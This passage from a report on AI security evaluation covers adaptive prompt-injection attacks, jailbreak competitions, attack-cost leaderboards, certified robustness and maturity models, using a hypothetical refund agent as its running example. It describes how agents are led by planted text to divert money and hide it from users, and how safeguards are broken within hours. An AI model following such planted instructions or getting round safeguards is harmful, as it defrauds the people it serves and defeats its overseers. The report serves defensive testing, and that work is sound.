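Fixed attacks on two of the prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, adaptive attacks succeeded at least 71% of the time against each of the filters. Against a hidden check called MELON, on one model, the automated attacker's success rate rose from 76% without knowledge of the defence to 95% with a full description of it.

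The results also depend on the model behind the defence. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
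| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without any defence. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the model needed no protection, even though the adaptive attacker could break three-quarters of the scenarios.

Some of the increase in attack success rate comes from extra tries, because the fixed attack was a single template, while the adaptive attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario. But a customer can retry as well. The study's conclusion that prompt-based defences add no robustness fits Gemini but not GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Over 80 scenarios, a gap that large is probably not due to chance. Still, a defence that fails in nearly half the scenarios would be a poor reason to raise the refund limit.

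The study also held a competition in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Part of the human advantage came from the number of people trying, since the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

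The researchers allowed attackers large computing resources to find out whether each defence could fail, and did not try to establish how much effort that takes. They also did not rank the defences. They followed each one's original test procedure where possible, so the rates come from different benchmarks and aren't comparable across all 12.

Later work has found the same pattern, though not always such a large gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a separate study in which adaptive attackers with access to the model's internals succeeded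 more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested.

Attacks adapted to one model may do little against another. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that an automated attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open-weight model and about 5% against GPT-5. Attacks optimised on small models did not transfer to GPT-5. This gives the retailer some protection, because a fraudster can't simply perfect an attack at home on a free model. But the refund agent answers anyone who writes to it, so a fraudster can practise on it directly.

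### Public attack competitions

Competitions collect attacks from far more people than any company could hire. Gray Swan ran the largest of 2025 from March 8 to April 6, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their operators' policies. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed on every type of target behaviour. Instructions planted in outside content had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

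The later competition, with 464 participants, set a harder task. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). For the refund agent, this would mean diverting a customer's money while telling the customer that everything had gone well. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

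Competitors broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so competitors were not running out of attacks when the contest closed. The organisers let them see the whole conversation that preceded the planted text, which an outsider normally couldn't. They also switched off extended reasoning for most models, which may have made those models easier to mislead.

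Most attempts failed in both competitions, which seems typical. *SoK* (2026), a survey of public prompt-injection data, found that only about 2% of distinct submissions to two other competitions achieved their goal. A low average attack success rate can therefore occur even when a system is vulnerable to the strongest attacks.

Gray Swan now runs its prompt-injection contest repeatedly, with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 and describes a further three-week contest against agents as their makers deploy them. Such a contest would suit the retailer's question better because it leaves the surrounding safeguards in place.

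### Defences that faced adaptive attackers from the start

Some developers now train models against an attacker that keeps improving, as image researchers learned to do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained its automated red-teaming agent alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, while the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task, so they gained nothing by refusing everything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

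GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the competition with 464 participants. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on stronger attacks than it had trained on, and on kinds of task it had not trained on. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. The training clearly generalised, but the perfect score on old human attacks greatly overstated the model's resistance to harder ones.

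Google DeepMind found a similar difference in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that known attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then had 16 cooperating AI agents search for new attacks in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries in each. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the agents succeeded.

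| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon withstood the weaker attacker in every scenario, even though that attacker was adaptive. It failed in a third of the scenarios against a stronger attacker with more tries. A test result that shows no successful attacks can therefore go out of date even if the system doesn't change, because attackers get access to better models.

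The 34% probably overstates the danger to a finished product. Google switched off the defences outside the model, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health reading while the agent was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might be more suspicious of a harmful instruction, such as one to redirect a refund. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with the defences outside the model on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

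Adaptive testing is not yet routine everywhere. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as still limited in scope for web agents.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to put the protection in ordinary software around it. The payment tool's $200 limit is a simple example. More elaborate designs check every action against rules, or have the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text. One of these designs, CaMeL, allowed no successful injections within its threat model on AgentDojo, and completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

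*The Attacker Moves Second* left out designs of this kind because attacks on them could not have succeeded in most of its scenarios, so its poor results for 12 defences don't apply to them. But CaMeL's result came from a fixed set of attacks, and Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the same kind of evidence once made the weaker defences look strong.

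They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules on what the agent may do. The average attack success rate across three types of task was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it under a fixed attack, and 2.6% with it under an attack they had adapted to it. They acknowledge that an adapted attack that does worse than the fixed one may simply be weak. They also used a single small model, which completed 45.2% of its tasks under attack without Progent and only 27.1% with it. All four work for a company that builds such tools. The result is encouraging, but the test fell far short of the testing that broke the 12 earlier defences.

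*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that succeeded used ordinary program code to check each response before it reached the user, and no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks. However, most harms are harder for a program to recognise than a secret it has been given.

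These designs are particularly difficult to apply to the refund agent because it has to act on what strangers send. A courier's letter is legitimate evidence for a refund, so an agent that ignored outside text couldn't do its job. Rules can fix the amount and destination of a payment, but they can't establish whether the letter is true. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem in the area. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action, but people get tired of approving things. Limits on actions also don't prevent harm from text alone, such as a misleading summary of a customer's rights.

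### Certified robustness

For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no attack within a stated limit will work, so nobody has to search for one. This is called certified robustness. A common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A slight alteration to the original barely changes the noisy copies as a whole, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

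Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the leading answer with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. The answer then stays the same for every alteration smaller than:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is about 0.64. The guarantee covers attackers who know everything about the classifier and have unlimited computing power, so adapting doesn't help them.

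The limit is small, though. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An alteration of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them changes each by about 0.0017, which is less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. A visible sticker can easily exceed the limit. The certificate applies to only one picture at a time, and it doesn't show that the original answer was right. Because testers estimate p from a sample, there is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

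Nobody has extended this kind of guarantee to open-ended language systems, mainly because it is hard to define a small alteration to text. "Approve the refund" and "don't approve the refund" are almost identical as text, while two versions of the same fraud may share no words. Certificates exist for narrow text problems, such as a classifier whose input an attacker can change only by swapping words for listed synonyms, but a dishonest customer has no reason to keep to such a list or to start from an honest message. An image classifier also picks one label from a fixed set, whereas an agent writes free text and takes actions, so a proof would first need an exact definition of acceptable behaviour.

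Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved it by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. This worked because database languages have a formal grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and current models don't reliably keep the two apart. As with formal verification, guarantees for the refund agent are for now realistic only for the software around the model.

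### What regression tests add

A regression test repeats an old attack after every change to check that a fixed flaw hasn't come back. This is worth automating, since rerunning every past successful attack could reveal within hours that a supplier's update has made an old refund fraud possible again.

Rerunning old attacks can also show that a newer version of a model resists them better. Dziemian and colleagues repeated 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on 15 models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

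Test results depend heavily on which old attacks are reused. None of the attacks that had broken the weakest open-weight model in the rerun worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. If the retailer fills its regression set with attacks on weaker agents, its own agent will pass almost automatically.

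Attacks also sometimes failed when repeated on a model they had already broken, so one failed rerun is weak evidence that a flaw is gone. The retailer should repeat each old attack several times, as in the original test.

Even a well-built regression test is evidence only that known flaws have stayed fixed. *AutoPI* quotes a recent system card's warning that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security", and the results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon support this warning. Maturity scoring tends to blur the difference between keeping known flaws fixed and resisting new attacks. To score 4 out of 5 for adversarial testing on the SANS questionnaire, an organisation must, among other things, run automated attacks in its release process, but the description doesn't require those attacks to be new. The retailer could meet that part by replaying the same 520 attacks for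 years.

An assessor could fix this by asking for two records. One would show which old attacks the retailer reruns, how many times, and with what results. The other would show when someone last attacked the current version with methods designed for it, what they knew about its defences, which models they used, and how many attempts they had. The retailer should then add any attack that succeeds in the adaptive test to the set it reruns.

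## Measuring robustness by the cost of breaking a system

If a determined attacker can break almost any AI system, a pass or fail verdict doesn't help a buyer much. Testers can instead measure how much time, skill or money an attacker needs to break the system. Makers of safes have worked this way for decades. In the US rating system, a TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack by expert testers with common tools. A shop can use that rating to judge whether a guard would arrive before a burglar gets in.

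Measuring robustness by cost also reflects how attackers choose targets. A customer who wants $40 back won't spend a week trying to break the refund agent, and a fraud ring that finds one retailer too expensive to attack will probably move on to another.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurements of the time needed to break a system come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By then, the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they had tested. The answers the jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

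The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke one in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Breaking the other required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. A novice would probably have needed far longer.

Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a 40-fold improvement "between model generations" without mentioning biology, so a reader could easily take it as a claim about safeguards in general.

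The size of the increase is also uncertain because search time depends partly on luck. Suppose each figure comes from one search, and search times follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for the wait until a random event. The 95% interval for the true ratio then runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The change from a known weakness to a new attack is better evidence of progress than the 40-fold increase.

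Protection varied much more elsewhere. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, and systems answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute's red team says finding a jailbreak takes about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and five hours for others. For some kinds of request, it takes only about ten minutes.

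Open-weight models are especially hard to protect. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from the 2025 competition with 1.8 million attempts, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. It argues that even imperfect safeguards can give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

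### The institute's 2026 results

Experts still needed only hours to break a model's safeguards in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This jailbreak was probably the one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent, reports that the institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 Sol launched, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long agent tasks and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations.

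The 2026 results show that an expert can still break a well-funded developer's safeguards within a working day. A cyber jailbreak took six hours and a biological one took seven, but these times don't show a trend because the subjects and systems differ.

### A leaderboard in dollars

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates the monetary cost of jailbreaking four models tested with several hundred thousand prompts.

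The testers started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. Software chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it worked on at least three-quarters of that domain's 72 requests. To save money, the testers ran this full test only on attacks that had worked on half of two smaller sets.

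| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,000 |

FAR.AI also tested three earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Ten expert-chosen attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

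The announcement says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, contradicts this. Each of the 63 attacks was universal in at least one domain, but none was universal in biology. The $58 is the money spent on random search divided by the 63 attacks.

FAR.AI calculated its $24 figure for Grok's weakest domain, cyber, in the same way. Dividing by the number of jailbreaks makes a domain look cheap to break if many of them are slight variations on one idea. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated the expected cost of finding one. By that estimate, Grok's cheapest domain is chemical, at $102, and cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where attacks succeeded, at $206.

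### Working through the cost formula

The estimate assumes an attacker who picks candidate attacks at random and tries each one on 8 requests. The attacker drops a candidate if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise extends the test to 103 attempts to confirm its reliability. By a standard calculation, 103 is the smallest sample size at which the test would wrongly accept an attack with a 75% success rate at most 5% of the time and correctly accept one with an 85% rate at least 80% of the time.

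The expected cost is then:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × r

- c is the average price of one attempt, based on the fees for using the model.
- s is the share of candidates that pass the first 8 attempts.
- V is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so V ÷ W is how many the attacker tries on average before one works.
- r corrects for duplication. It is 1 if the working attacks have nothing in common, and higher if they are variations on the same idea.

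Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, 10% of 1,000 candidates pass the first stage, 20 should pass both, and r is 2. The attacker should expect to spend:

$0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $175

Without the quick first stage, every candidate would need 103 attempts and the cost would be $1,030. FAR.AI found a similar saving for Grok's chemical domain, where the cost was $102 with the first stage and $719 without it.

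FAR.AI also varied the settings of the first stage. The median cost of breaking Grok across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925, and the cost for Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300. Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

### When no attack works

If no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then uses the rule of three and sets W to 3. With 1,000 candidates, an attacker would have to try 333 on average. In the example above, with r set to 1, this costs about $3,400 if the attacker runs all 103 attempts every time, or about $270 if every candidate fails the first stage.

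FAR.AI published the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain where it found nothing, with or without the first stage. Under the formula, the first stage should reduce the bound by a factor of up to 13, and differences in the models' prices should also change it. The $14,200 therefore looks more like a common ceiling than an estimate for any particular model.

FAR.AI's lower bound applies to the average cost of finding a jailbreak, so some attackers can spend less. For example, if 3 in 1,000 candidates work, an attacker has about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. FAR.AI therefore overstates its result when it says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least the bound to find a jailbreak, if one exists.

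The bound also depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random attacks without success, the bound would have doubled, even though the models were the same. The "over a hundredfold" gap in the announcement therefore partly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. The bound is between 69 times (cyber) and 139 times (chemical) the single-attacker estimates for Grok.

FAR.AI's automated judge is another source of uncertainty. In 600 responses labelled by people, it missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it misses a third at random, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the required 75%. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology, so the misses probably aren't random. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for the four newest models is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

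FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some jailbreaks, but argues that the judge's error rates don't affect comparisons between models. However, the labelled responses from Claude and GPT models included no successful jailbreaks, so the share of jailbreaks the judge would miss on those models is unknown.

### The price depends on the attacker

The estimated cost of breaking a model can vary greatly with the attacker. FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,000, yet the UK institute's experts broke it within hours. Even at $300 an hour, a ten-hour search would cost only $3,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods, although OpenAI dealt with the reported attacks before launch, which may have made the released model harder to break, and the institute's testing covered only cyber.

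FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which have broken many defences that withstood fixed ones. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said explicitly that the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test. The technical report explains that adaptive searches would cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests. That is a fair reason for a tester to omit them, but an attacker has to pay for only one search.

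Skill matters even when the attacks are fixed. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. An expert would therefore need to try one or two combinations to find one that works this broadly, while a random search would need about 16. FAR.AI says its dollar figures assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, and that for anyone else they indicate relative difficulty rather than an actual price.

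Breaking a system can also take far less effort once an attack becomes public. The ten-minute jailbreak was quick because somebody else had already found the weakness. If the seven-hour attack had leaked, the next person might have needed only minutes to repeat it, until the developer fixed the weakness. Evaluators should therefore report whether an estimate of effort covers finding an attack or only reusing one.

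Automation has a similar effect. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems at a cost of about $330 and $210. Those figures exclude the researchers' work developing the method, but later users wouldn't have to repeat all of it. Each attack also needed more than 600,000 queries, which a company might notice.

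AI can attack ordinary software cheaply too. Notebookcheck describes a test in which AI agents tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable book-review app. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, at $9.46 per success, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 3 of 10, at $0.62 per success. An attacker who can try many times may prefer the cheaper model. A well-built payment tool should be much harder to break than this app.

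The dollar cost of an attack also changes whenever an AI company changes its prices. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes counting the arithmetic operations an attack takes instead. This would make automated attacks easier to compare over time, but it would leave out the hours a human expert spends.

None of these measures shows what the attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks on how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). FAR.AI checked that answers were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not that they were correct.

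Newer models have come out since the leaderboard's first edition. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar costs, because a single break may not be reusable and the two organisations used different attacks.

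### The case for a minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed types reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lags behind defences its competitors already use. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, many other jailbreaks and other kinds of harm, so a model could pass without being secure.

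FAR.AI's main argument is that attackers such as terrorists can try another model when one refuses to help, so one developer's excellent safeguards achieve little while an equally capable model remains easy to break. In the announcement, FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with existing defences. It also suggests that governments could use the standard when buying AI and when deciding which models to test most closely.

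*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

A minimum standard seems worthwhile, partly because it is easier to agree on what is clearly inadequate than on what is safe enough. But developers can train their models on the listed techniques, and passing will then mean less. FAR.AI plans to keep updating the standard. The standard also can't control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it reduces an attacker's options but doesn't eliminate them.

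The tests would be of limited use to the retailer because they send requests straight to a model that has no tools, and none of the requests is about refunds. A pass would be a reason to think the supplier takes safeguards seriously, but the retailer would still need to find out how much it costs to cheat its own agent.

### Putting a price on refund fraud

The retailer could define a break as a reusable script that obtains a wrongful refund on at least three of four test orders. It would then give several kinds of attacker a fixed budget and record what each had spent when it found such a script. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

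| Attacker | Limit set in advance | First working script | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns clerk with no AI experience | 16 hours | None | Over 16 hours |
| AI security specialist | 40 hours | After 11 hours | $1,650 at $150 an hour |
| AI agent that adapts its attacks | $500 in fees | After 900 conversations | $90 |

The retailer should plan around the $90, because attackers will use the cheapest method they can. It should also repeat each search from scratch, since one result may be luck. When better attacking models come out, it should run the test again. The report should keep the clerk's result as "over 16 hours", because leaving out failed searches would make the agent look easier to break than it is.

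The next step is to compare the cost with the attacker's potential gain. At $40 per refund, a $90 script pays for itself on the third use. The retailer could make the search more expensive by limiting each account to three refund conversations a month, so 900 conversations in a month would take 300 accounts. It could also reduce the gain by sending every customer's second claim to an employee. Neither change depends on the model resisting the attack, and either might protect the retailer more than a better-trained model would.

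This arithmetic works for thieves because they want a profit. Someone who wants to build a weapon may not care about losing money, so a $14,000 cost might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group. For such people, the skill needed and the chance of getting caught may matter more than the cost.

### What a bounty reveals

Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, give another estimate of the cost of breaking a system. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for certain universal jailbreaks in high-risk subjects such as biology. This is close to FAR.AI's $14,200 bound, but that bound comes from the testers' own costs, while a company sets its reward partly according to how much it wants the information.

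How people respond to a bounty is more informative than its size. If someone claims it within a day, the flaw was probably cheap to find. If nobody claims it for a year, the flaw may be expensive to find, but the risk of earning nothing also limits how much researchers will spend looking. A researcher with a 10% chance of winning $25,000 can justify spending at most $2,500 on the search. An unclaimed $25,000 bounty is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak costs $25,000 to find.

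Researchers may also stay away if, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation is paid to find jailbreaks, so it would benefit from better disclosure arrangements. Still, a researcher who fears legal trouble is unlikely to take part for any ordinary reward.

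Competition prizes can understate the cost of an attack. In the 2025 contest with 1.8 million attempts, prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack. But many participants won nothing for their time, and many of the attacks were probably similar, so nobody could count on buying a particular new attack at that price.

The retailer could offer $1,000 for any script that meets its definition of a break, and give testers written permission to try their scripts on a copy of the agent that issues no real money. If a working script arrives the next morning, the retailer will know that $1,000 was more than enough, and it can start fixing the flaw.

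## Whether higher maturity and more testing go with fewer incidents

A maturity level doesn't measure any particular system, but if companies at higher levels reliably had fewer or milder security incidents, the retailer could use a supplier's level as a rough forecast, much as car insurers use a driver's age. No published study appears to have tested whether incidents fall as levels rise in the AI maturity models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have compared maturity with defects since the 1990s, and from insurers, who can match security questionnaires with claims.

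### What would validate a score

*Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) sets out several tests for a maturity score. Different assessors should give the same organisation about the same score. The questions should cover the right subjects, which is largely a matter of expert judgement. Most importantly, the score should predict later performance (predictive validity). For security, this means testing the score against incidents that occur after the assessment.

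The AI security maturity models rest mostly on expert judgement. The Cloud Security Alliance had specialists draft and revise its indicators, and it calls its levels qualitative. It says hundreds of organisations have used its older model for cloud security. That shows they find such models helpful, but not that the levels predict anything. Organisations may replace an indicator with one of their own if it represents the same level. This flexibility is sensible for planning, but two companies at Level 3 may then have met quite different requirements, which would complicate any study of what Level 3 predicts.

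The Alliance's model came out in May 2026, so no study could yet have followed its users for a year. A study would also need many companies. If 10% of companies at a low maturity level and 7% at a high level had a serious AI incident each year, researchers would need about 1,350 companies at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A cheaper study could have one outside team attack agents from a few dozen companies, with the same budget for each company, and compare the results with the companies' maturity levels. It would test whether the levels predict robustness, though not incidents, and would take less than a year.

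### Do assessors agree, and do companies answer accurately?

Goldenson and colleagues report two small tests of agreement from trials of SPICE, a project to create an international standard for assessing software processes. In each, two teams independently rated one process at the same organisation. They gave the same rating 77% of the time in one test and 78% in the other. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

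κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the teams agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.59 and 0.70, which count as "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on a common scale.

These figures probably overstate how consistent assessments are in general. Under the guidelines for such tests, both teams attend the same interviews and read the same documents, so they can differ only in how they interpret the evidence. Two firms that a supplier hired separately would also pick different projects to examine. The teams agreed less on high ratings, which suppliers would most like to advertise. In a separate survey from the trials, 10 of 27 respondents from assessed organisations thought the results depended too much on the assessors' expertise and judgement.

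Self-reported answers can be fairly accurate when companies know the facts and have little reason to exaggerate. In a survey of organisations that trained assessors had already visited, Goldenson and colleagues found little difference between the maturity level people reported and the official one. Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory government survey in Israel for *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. Only 39% of the 993 firms that knew about a national cybersecurity directive said they had fully implemented it, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty.

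A supplier answering a customer's questionnaire has more reason to exaggerate, and it may not know the facts about its own use of AI. Cycode surveyed 400 organisations and found AI-generated code in all of them, but only 19% claimed to see everywhere AI was in use and how, so most admitted to gaps in what they knew. Contradictory answers in other surveys that Cycode cites show that some companies also overstate what they can see. Measuring the overstatement would require comparing a company's answers with an independent inventory of its AI.

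### Maturity and defects in ordinary software

Early evidence for software maturity models came largely from success stories. Goldenson and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish the results of failed improvement programmes, and that companies at the lowest maturity levels often have no records to publish.

Surveys reduce the first problem. The same researchers describe a survey of 138 people at 56 organisations, one to three years after an assessment. At level 3, 80% rated their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. Respondents were rating their own employers, and those who had worked hard to reach level 3 may have been inclined to think it helped. But the answers of managers, developers and those responsible for process improvement didn't differ consistently.

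Vendors' figures require more caution. One consultancy reported that companies that moved up its seven-step scale cut defects by 90%. According to Goldenson and colleagues, the consultancy had asked project teams to reconstruct missing effort data from memory, and had estimated missing defect counts using data from similar companies.

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) uses project data on 30 products from one large IT company. Higher maturity went with higher quality, measured as fewer defects found in testing for a given amount of code. The more mature processes took extra effort, but the company saved more effort by having less to redo. An earlier paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), apparently covers the same products. It reports that each improvement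 raised quality by less than the one before, and that maturity reduced the defects customers found mainly by improving the earlier development work. It therefore concludes that a company can't "test" quality into a product at the end. The retailer's equivalent would be to build a payment tool that enforces its limits before anyone red-teams the agent.

The total number of defects can fall faster than the number of serious ones. At Hewlett-Packard, nine years of process improvement cut defects per amount of code by a factor of six, but critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) cites this result and reports the opposite pattern at another company, based on 7,545 defects in one large inventory system over 20 years, as the company rose from maturity level 1 to level 5.

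Each additional level went with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the share of development defects that were severe. For defects that users found after release, the fall was about 14 points. The benefit for development defects depended heavily on the project:

| Type of project | Severe share of development defects, level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High complexity | 65.8% | 45.4% |
| Low complexity | 61.3% | 60.2% |
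| Large | 68.9% | 44.3% |
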